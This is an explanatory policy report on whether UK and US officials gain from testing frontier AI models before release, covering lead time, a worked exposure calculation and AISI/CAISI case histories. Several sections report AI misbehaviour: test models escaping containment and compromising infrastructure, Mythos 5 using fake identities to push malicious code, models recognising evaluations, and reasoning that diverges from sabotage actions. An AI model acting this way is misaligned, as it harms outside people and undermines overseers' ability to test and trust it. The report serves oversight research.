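# Government access to frontier AI models before release: does it help officials prepare for security and economic shocks?

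## What officials hope to gain from seeing a model early

Since 2023, governments have asked AI companies to let officials see and test new frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, before the public can use them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, do much of the testing. Pre-release access means officials' use of a model, or of detailed information about it, before its public release. Lead time is the time between officials' first access and the release.

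Officials hope to use the lead time to prepare. A model that finds security holes in software faster than people can fix them could set off a wave of break-ins, and a model that does office work cheaply could unsettle markets or hiring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may impose measures that fail or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Early access is an attempt to get the evidence sooner. The alternative is post-release monitoring, which means learning a model's effects after launch from usage records, incident reports, tests of the released model and economic data. Early access is useful only if it adds something to that monitoring, so much of the argument is about what would have happened without it.

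### From training to general release

A developer first trains a model on very large amounts of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The developer's staff start using the model, and testers, including some from outside the company, probe it. The developer may then give it to a limited group before offering it to everyone. These stages overlap, and companies divide them differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, has only three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

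Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in spring 2026, shows how long the stages can take. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model's abilities and tests, early signs during training worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use the model widely, which it had not done for any earlier model. Internal use began on 24 February. Six weeks later, on 7 April, the company announced that it would not release the model generally and would offer it to a limited set of organisations for defensive security work. Organisations that get a model before general release, chiefly to strengthen their defences, are called trusted partners. Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, followed in June, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

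Six weeks is not unusually long. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. During such a period, the developer knows far more about the model than anyone else does. According to *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), defenders get a real chance to prepare only "weeks or months" after a lab understands what its model can do.

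In June 2023, just after three labs had promised the British government early access, Mulani and Whittlestone argued in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that access to finished models might not close the "foresight gap". They suggested written reports before, during and after training, ideally with one at least a month before training began and another at least a month before release. Officials would supplement these reports by using the model directly shortly before release.

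Earlier access gives officials more time to prepare, but a model changes during training, so a result from an early version may not hold for the one the public gets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system externally, and that governments generally can see little of what happens inside the company before then. This limited view matters more as models improve. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". A government test in May, a month before release, would come too late if a thief had copied the model in March or the model had already done damage on its developer's own network.

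### Four things called early access

The phrase "early access" covers at least four arrangements, and they give officials very different things to work with.

The simplest form of early access is a briefing, in which the developer tells officials what it has found. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview while it was withholding the model from the public. A briefing can happen in a day and needs no technical staff, but officials then depend on the developer's own tests and candour. Mulani and Whittlestone point out that a written report can include information officials couldn't get by using the model themselves, such as the results of tests the government has no means to run and the amount of computing power used in training.

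A further step is for an agency to use the model itself, for example to examine its own software. That access can come long after the model is announced. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June 2026, two months after the announcement, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Even then, it lacked clear guidance from the White House.

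Testers usually also want a version of the model with reduced safeguards. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. They can hide a dangerous ability without removing it, and an attacker can still use that ability by finding a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that makes its safeguards fail. Anthropic used a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview, which has no safeguards, in some of its evaluations to measure such abilities directly. Testers can separately try to break the safeguards on the ordinary version. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes CAISI's agreements with the main US labs, which provide for voluntary tests of unreleased models.

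Such testing is also risky. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper of October 2026, describes an internal security evaluation in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government laboratory that receives a model with similarly reduced safeguards faces the same containment problem.

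The last arrangement gives officials the power to delay, restrict or forbid a release. Unlike the others, it lets them set the lead time instead of accepting what the developer's schedule allows. The US government went this far in June 2026, when it cut off access to Anthropic's model and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026, *The Next Mythos Moments*). Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, had gone further and called for models to pass a safety review like the one for new drugs. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think this power could undermine more limited forms of access, because a company that expects bad news to lead to a ban, and has no duty to share it, may hesitate to tell officials anything.

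### How lead time is supposed to help

The cyber version of the argument borrows from coordinated disclosure, an established practice in software security. A researcher who finds a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker can use, tells the software maker privately and allows time for a patch to fix it before publishing. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal that drew on interviews with 66 experts, applies the same idea to what an AI model can do. A "finder", often the developer, reports a dangerous ability to a "coordinator" in government, who passes the report to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on it.

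The proposal describes a hypothetical case in which a developer discovers, partway through training, that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. The developer reports this to the coordinator, who informs CISA. CISA repeats the test, is alarmed and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then use the model to look for flaws in several sectors, and the infrastructure owners patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and finds few flaws left to exploit.

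Ball and Frazier sketch a shorter process that uses powers US agencies already hold. Labs would let CAISI test a model two or three weeks before release. If CAISI concluded that the model would expose important systems, it would tell CISA at once. Under the statute, CISA's director would then have to judge whether a significant incident was "likely to occur imminently". If so, the director could draw on a federal fund to help local governments, companies and others find weaknesses and protect their networks. That judgement looks like the weakest step, because the director would have to decide whether an incident was imminent using only test results from an unreleased model.

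In both versions, officials learn what the model can do, they warn the people exposed, and protection begins before attackers have the model. Each step takes days. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* sets out two conditions, at least one of which must hold for the head start to last: hostile actors do not yet know that the ability exists, or they know but cannot get a system that has it. A general release ends the first condition and, if the safeguards fail, the second as well.

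The greatest danger may come after release, though, when a model's abilities become widely available. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between the first frontier model with a given ability and the wide availability of that ability the "adaptation buffer". This gap closes because the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly once someone has reached it. It closes permanently when an open-weight model has the ability, because anyone can download and run the model's trained parameters, and the developer can neither recall them nor see how people use them. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, estimate from past trends that open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months. On this view, the officials' lead time before release is only the first part of a longer period for preparation. It is still useful, because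 a government that knows in March what everyone will be able to do by November can start on slow preparations.

Some critics of heavy AI regulation also see a benefit in early evaluation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* grants that voluntary evaluation before release, done well, could give defenders more time. But it argues that attempts to contain the technology will keep eroding, because hostile states can match frontier abilities within months. How much time defenders need depends on the threat. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks might have been enough for the software companies that had early access to Mythos. Vaccines, disease surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer, so defenders with a month's notice of a model that helps people make pathogens could barely begin the work.

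The same steps are harder to carry out for an economic shock. Officials would learn which tasks a model performs reliably and at what price, then warn finance ministries, central banks, employment agencies and perhaps the most exposed firms. Those bodies could revise their forecasts, check that banks could withstand a fall in asset prices, or prepare help for workers in the affected occupations.

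Economic effects are harder to test for than security risks. A security test can produce a working attack, which is close to the harm itself, but no test of a model can show how many firms will buy it, how fast they will reorganise around it, or whom they will stop hiring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that pre-release tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because they leave out much of the complexity of real work. Economists disagree about how large the effects on employment will be. The early evidence in the report shows no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

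Economic shocks also differ in speed. Share prices can move within minutes of an announcement, whereas hiring changes over months or years. A few weeks' notice might let a central bank prepare for a fast shock, but a warning passed to many institutions could itself move the market. Officials will probably see a slower shock in the data while there is still time to respond, so early notice matters less.

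### The case for waiting

One advantage of post-release monitoring is that it observes real use. Testers before release have to guess what people will try, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. It also finds that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. After release, very large numbers of people try things that no test team thought of, including jailbreaks. Developers also rely on this evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents, along with pre-release tests, among the sources for its risk assessments.

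Monitoring also doesn't delay anyone. Ee and Kraprayoon, who favour giving defenders a head start, concede that holding a model back postpones its benefits, some of them lifesaving. They add that restricted access makes a developer's claims harder for outsiders to check and divides organisations into those with the model and those without it. A quick look by officials avoids most of these problems if it fits into the developer's existing schedule, but not if it moves the release date.

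Early access also creates a risk of leaks. Companies interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* feared losing trade secrets through weak security elsewhere, and Mulani and Whittlestone worried that information might reach competitors or people who would exploit it. A leak from a government office could harm more than the company, because attackers would learn that the ability exists while the systems it threatens are still vulnerable. Mulani and Whittlestone also warn that a lab that has to hand over its test results has a reason to run fewer tests.

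However, monitoring generally can't detect a problem until it has at least begun and become visible. With an open-weight model, there may be no usage records to monitor and no way to withdraw the product. Early access and monitoring also answer partly different questions, so a government could sensibly pay for both. It is still unclear how much early access adds, but a small calculation shows what that depends on.

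### A worked example

Suppose a new model can exploit many existing software flaws, and attackers can use it from the day of release.

With early access, officials get the model 30 days before release. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that 30 days is also the most that Executive Order 14409, the US order of June 2026, asks of developers before a covered frontier model goes to trusted partners. A covered frontier model is one whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. Officials spend the first 10 of those days learning what the model can do, so repair starts 20 days before release. The unrepaired share of the flaws then shrinks as exp(−t/τ), where t is the number of days since repair began and τ (tau) is the number of days it takes for the share to fall to about 37%. Under monitoring alone, someone notices the threat 14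 days after release and learning again takes 10 days, so repair starts 24 days after release.

Total exposure is the share of flaws still unrepaired, summed over every day after release. A day counts as 1 if no flaws have been repaired and as 0.5 if half have. The total is τ × exp(−20/τ) with early access and 24 + τ with monitoring alone.

| Pace of repair | Repaired by release, with early access | Exposure with early access | Exposure with monitoring alone | Reduction |
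|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 40 days | 39% | about 24 days | 64 days | 62% |
| τ = 200 days | 10% | about 181 days | 224 days | 19% |

When repair is quick, early access removes well over half of the exposure. When repair is slow, the 20 days of work before release close only a tenth of the flaws, so most of the danger remains on launch day. Early access saves a similar number of days in the two rows, 40 and 43, because repair starts 44 days sooner in both, but 43 days out of 224 is a modest gain. If a government in the second row could choose between early access and bringing τ down to 40, it should choose faster repair, which would cut exposure from 224 days to 64 with no early access at all.

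The other assumptions also matter. If officials got the model two weeks before release, the shortest period Ball and Frazier suggest, they would have time for only four days of repair before launch. Exposure at τ = 40 would be about 36 days, a reduction of 43%. If the developer published a frank account of the dangers on launch day, the 14-day delay in noticing them would disappear. Monitoring alone would then leave 50 days of exposure instead of 64, so early access would reduce exposure by less.

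Much of the economy will probably be slow to repair software flaws. Ee and Kraprayoon explain that developers must test each patch in case it breaks something else, and administrators must then install it without interrupting services that people depend on. Hospitals and water utilities often lack the staff to do this quickly. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says the value of early access depends on rapid prioritising and an effective repair process. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that 99% of the flaws the model had found still awaited attention in April 2026, although the search had been going for only about a month.

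The formula fits an economic shock poorly, because a labour market cannot be patched like software and exposure does not jump to its full level on launch day. The general point probably still applies. A finance ministry that needs a year to change a benefit system gains little from 30 days' notice, unless it has already drawn up the plan and is waiting for a reason to use it.

### What would count as evidence

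Governments often describe early access by the number of agreements signed or models tested. Those figures show that the access exists. Showing that it changed an outcome requires evidence that someone acted because of what early access revealed, that they acted sooner than they otherwise would have, and that the action had a measurable effect.

Suppose officials test a model on 1 May and warn a utility about a weakness, which the utility patches on 10 May. The model goes public on 31 May, with documentation that would have revealed the same weakness. Early access protected the utility at least three weeks sooner, and the number of machines patched by 31 May is a measure of that benefit. If officials instead issue a general warning on launch day that repeats the developer's own report, they could have given the same warning without early access, even if they had the model for a month.

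The second condition is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened if officials had no access. Evaluators can instead draw comparisons with similar flaws that the model did not find, with organisations or countries outside the arrangement, or with the date on which the developer already planned to tell everyone. Prevented attacks leave no record, so evaluators need effects that are easier to check, such as patch dates, the share of systems updated, a safeguard that the developer strengthened before launch or a forecast that a ministry revised. Secrecy makes some of this difficult for outsiders. The Federation of American Scientists complains that the US framework combines a classified threshold with unpublished criteria for choosing trusted partners.

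If a developer gives a browser maker early access to a model, the browser maker can use it to repair its own code before the model's release, perhaps without any help from officials. Such a case supports giving defenders a head start, but it supports giving governments one only if an official's warning, test or decision made the repair happen sooner or brought it to someone the developer would not have reached.

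## Britain's early access to AI models since 2023

In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government "early access" to their models, but nobody had yet worked out how this would operate. Mulani and Whittlestone, writing that week for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, worried that the government could not see advances in AI coming and so made policy in a hurry after each launch, as it had after ChatGPT's. They thought this "foresight gap" could widen because OpenAI had declined to say how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, and because more time might pass between the discovery of an ability and its announcement as labs tested models more carefully before release.

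They proposed a voluntary pilot scheme for the few models that used the most computing power or had the most general abilities. Labs would send "training run reports" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, which was then the government's AI policy unit. Each report would describe the model's intended uses and the results of every evaluation, including tests for dangerous abilities such as cyberattack and weapon design. It would also state how many chips the lab used, of what type, where and for how long. The evaluations would help officials prepare for the coming model, and the chip figures would help them forecast later ones.

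The scheme also called for a policy manager and two technical experts to turn the reports into recommendations for regulators, standards bodies and national emergency planners. Such a small team would have relied heavily on the labs' own evaluations. To reassure the labs, the government might promise to limit how it used the results, and perhaps offer some protection from legal liability.

### How the pledges became working access

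Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up AISI as Britain's own testing body in November 2023, and it recruited technical staff who could examine models directly. It evaluated more than 30 advanced models in about two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tested some of them before release, including in joint tests with its American counterpart in 2024. Developers also gave it versions that the public never used. For example, AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* covers a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a copy saved before the final version.

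Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through these early evaluations and say its work revolves around access to the most advanced models before deployment. Such access is much closer to the June 2023 pledges than to the training run reports, and the difference affects how early officials hear about a model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so a report one month before the announcement would have reached officials in early March, whether or not a testing team had the model by then.

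The pledges also never became legal duties. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain, AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and changing that would take legislation. Its access therefore lasts only as long as developers are willing and able to provide it. AISI has mostly shared its findings within government and with the companies concerned, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a test influenced a decision. Mythos Preview is a partial exception, because AISI published its test results.

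### What AISI found in Claude Mythos Preview

AISI ran two kinds of cyber test on the model. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion links many steps across several machines.

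AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test how well models can carry out a cyberattack. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

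Ten attempts can show that a full attack is possible, but they give only a rough idea of how often one would succeed. Three successes in ten attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. The simulation was also easier than many real targets. It had no staff defending it, lacked some common defensive tools, and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks on its own once given access. It could not say how the model would perform against well-defended ones.

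Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network leading to the industrial equipment, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment itself. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that by mid-May AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The increase from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself, because two versions with the same success rate of about 45% would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The first solution of Cooling Tower is more informative. An official who had planned around the April result would have needed to revise the plan within weeks.

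AISI does not say when it received the model, so its lead time before the 7 April announcement is unknown and could have been zero. It did have lead time before general release, since it had published both sets of results before Fable 5 made the same class of model available to the public in June.

Post-release monitoring could not have replaced this test in April, because the model had not been publicly released. Outsiders had Anthropic's own statements about the model, but most could not try it. AISI could check those statements independently and compare the model with earlier ones on the same tests. *That Mythos moment*, an account by the British law firm Stephenson Harwood, stresses the advantage of this comparison. AISI's findings were useful to a minister deciding whether a company was exaggerating, even if they came after the announcement.

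### What Britain did with the results

The most direct result of AISI's test was advice to organisations to install security updates, control who can use their systems, configure those systems safely and keep thorough logs. AISI also directed them to Cyber Essentials, a protection scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. AISI and the NCSC had also recently published joint guidance on how defenders could use advanced AI and prepare for attackers to use it.

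This was sensible advice, but a hospital or small business would have needed the protections in the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme even without the test, because the scheme covers common online threats whether or not they involve AI. The results gave organisations a stronger reason to act quickly. A rise in Cyber Essentials registrations after publication would suggest that they did, although the publicity around Anthropic's announcement could also explain it.

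That publicity was considerable. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, recalls crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, who feared that someone could use the model to attack the global financial system. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called the matter "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers". American officials also met with banks in April. Jones attributes the international meetings to fear of the model and does not link them to AISI's findings. Anthropic's decision to withhold its own product would have been alarming enough to prompt them.

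A financial response would be evidence that AISI's early access helped if, for example, the Bank of England had given banks an instruction based on AISI's results that Anthropic's published material could not have supported. The Last Ones might have justified such an instruction. It suggested that weakly defended company networks were in more danger than heavily defended ones, which could help a supervisor decide which firms to contact first.

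Ministers planned broader measures in the autumn. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes plans by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that operators of critical infrastructure would face tighter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. The government also planned to use frontier AI to defend its own departments and to expand the NCSC's help for businesses. By then the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, Britain's main intelligence agencies, had reportedly warned ministers about attacks using AI. These plans came six months and several models after the Mythos Preview test, so the test probably had only a small influence on them. The reporting rules would mainly improve monitoring, since a company can report a breach only after it has happened.

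### Models that recognise a test

AISI's cyber tests measure what a model can do when told to attack. Officials also want to know what a model will do when nobody has told it to misbehave. Pre-release tests are less reliable for this because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Anthropic reported about 29% for Mythos Preview, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The figures come from different tests, so the gap between them does not measure how much models changed over the year. In separate work, AISI found that every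 model it tested, including Mythos Preview, could reliably distinguish AISI's scenarios from records of real use when asked to.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. But once nearly every transcript contains that suspicion, testers have few transcripts without it for comparison. They also rely on the model's written reasoning to detect the suspicion, and AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A lower figure for a future model could therefore mean either that it suspects tests less often or that it writes down less of its reasoning.

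A model's written reasoning can also mislead. AISI examined cases in which a model continued sabotage it had reasoned about earlier in the record. Mythos Preview's reasoning did not match its actions in 65% of these cases, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models, and AISI does not know why.

These problems weaken the case for early access less for cyber testing than for predicting how a model will behave. A model that completes a 32-step attack in a simulation has the ability to do so, whether or not it detects the test. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that detects a test could perform below its ability. The Institute for Security and Technology considers pre-release tests necessary but would base control of AI mainly on gradual release, live data on how models behave in use, incident handling and repeated authorisation. That seems right for questions about behaviour,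 because real use gives a model fewer signs of a test, but officials who wait for real use lose their lead time.

### The July 2026 incident

Testing can also cause the harm that officials hope to prevent. In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to test the models' full capabilities. In 10 of the runs, models acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

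AISI investigated and found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome. The behaviour had begun on 25 July. Staff discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no system for monitoring this kind of test in real time.

Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued. It took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. These rates are a poor forecast of ordinary use because some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The runs were also not fully independent, since one agent left accounts and material online that later agents found and used.

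Mythos 5 was already in limited release at the time of the incident. Anthropic had made it available to a small number of trusted partners in June, when it released Fable 5 to the public, but AISI was testing a configuration that no customer could buy. The same risk applies to tests before release, because evaluators have commonly used similar settings for them.

AISI later recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why the model behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. They advise treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model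 says it believes the situation is artificial.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. If awareness explains it, a good test result before release would offer little reassurance about how a model will behave afterwards.

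The incident taught AISI something that neither it nor the public had seen so clearly before, but the lesson came weeks after trusted partners had received the model. It is therefore better evidence for continued testing than for lead time. AISI responded by tightening controls on internet access, monitoring tests live and adding checks that tasks can be solved as intended. These precautions take staff and time, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators already under strain from rapid releases and rising computing costs. When a laboratory has only a few weeks before a launch, each day it spends on containment noticeably reduces the time left for testing.

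### American agencies first

In September 2026 Britain was denied early access to an Anthropic model for a political reason. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cyber defence and life sciences, on 1 September and offered it only to approved American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first Anthropic model AISI had no chance to test before launch. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), the company did not explain the decision or connect it with the July incident. OpenAI was still cooperating, and Jones notes that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model in the week of its release.

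On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that a British official confirmed the report. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Presumably, either American agencies had finished reviewing Astra before AISI tested it, or the policy was looser than the official suggested.

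Anthropic appeared to comply with the request, but OpenAI's response is less certain because it declined to comment. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Butcher writes that White House pressure also caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. If so, the pressure began at least three weeks before it became public. The companies had good reason to take such a request seriously, since the US government had temporarily stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models in June.

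The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again share models with AISI before release. Butcher attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer for Anthropic's models, because Mythos 5.1 had launched without a British test 40 days before the reversal.

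Britain had no lead time for Mythos 5.1. A rule that put American agencies first would not always have had so severe an effect, but it would have limited Britain's lead time to the days remaining after the American review. If US agencies received a model 30 days before release and took 20 days to review it, AISI would get it 10 days before release. On the assumptions of the worked example above, AISI would spend those 10 days learning what the model can do, and British repairs would start on launch day. If repair is quick (τ = 40 days), total exposure would be 40 days, compared with about 24 if AISI had received the model at the same time as the US agencies. If the American review took all 30 days, repairs would start 10 days after launch and exposure would rise to 50 days, compared with 64 under monitoring alone.

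The real loss could be smaller, because British and American organisations use much of the same software, and a patch issued after an American warning protects both. The loss would be larger for systems specific to Britain, which American agencies have less reason to examine. Britain would also lose its independent check on what companies and the US government said about a model.

AISI's later test of a pre-release Mythos 5.2 suggests that the restored access works, but it still depends on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to develop work that relies less on goodwill, such as verification research and Inspect, its free evaluation software, which public testers in the United States and elsewhere already use. Legislation could require companies to share models with AISI, but the US government could still tell an American company to wait, and the company would then have to disobey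 one of the two governments.

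## US agreements with AI developers since 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US government signed its first agreements to test AI models before release, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The body now known as CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed for the government. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the centre would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. It would work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements together with Britain's AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as not legally binding. The United States therefore relied on the companies' goodwill, as Britain did, although American companies have more reason to please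 their own government than a foreign one.

### What the companies supply

CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI on 5 May 2026. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had by then renegotiated theirs to fit the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 policy programme. The plan gives CAISI the lead in assessing AI models for national security.

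According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers give CAISI their models before release, and CAISI can continue testing them after release. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

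The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers can use secret information, for example to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct. But software makers and hospitals that might need to act on a classified result would be less likely to hear of it.

NIST did not state how long before release CAISI receives the models, which ones it has tested, or what happens if it finds a serious danger. Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, although NIST had also sent the text out by email. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, could not get an explanation for the removal.

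In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary to ask why CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The centre was still publishing nothing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

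### How many tests came before release

NIST reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total probably includes tests done after release, because NIST's preceding sentence covers tests both before and after release, and CAISI has also tested Chinese models that were already public. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* likewise counts only "some" of the evaluations as tests of unreleased models. Claims Journal gives the figure straight after a sentence about pre-release access, which could suggest that all the evaluations took place before launch.

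The public record indicates that CAISI had tested at least six models by May 2026. At least two were still unreleased, since NIST referred to unreleased "models" in the plural. One may have been Mythos Preview, which was available only to trusted partners. At least four others had since been released: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. The total could be much higher, and one model can account for several evaluations.

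### The joint tests of late 2024

CAISI and AISI published detailed results for two of those models. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and then o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. The institutes ran separate tests and compared each model with similar ones already in use. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with its earlier version and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and o1 with all four of those models.

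The table combines the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In the machine-learning test, a model had to make another AI model faster or more accurate. A score of 100% means the tested model matched the best improvement by humans.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
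|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Machine-learning improvement (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither Sonnet nor o1 was a large advance on the models people could already use. Sonnet solved one fewer of the 40 cyber challenges than the best comparison model. o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model did, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved.

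The same models' scores also changed between rounds. The second round used the four models from the first as comparisons, so their results should have been similar. But the upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on machine-learning improvement in the first round, and none of the four scored above 49% in the second. On the apprentice-level cyber tasks, the best score among the four rose from 36% to 46%. Changes in the test set-up or chance could explain these shifts. Either way, a ten-point gap between a new model and an old one was weak evidence of a real difference.

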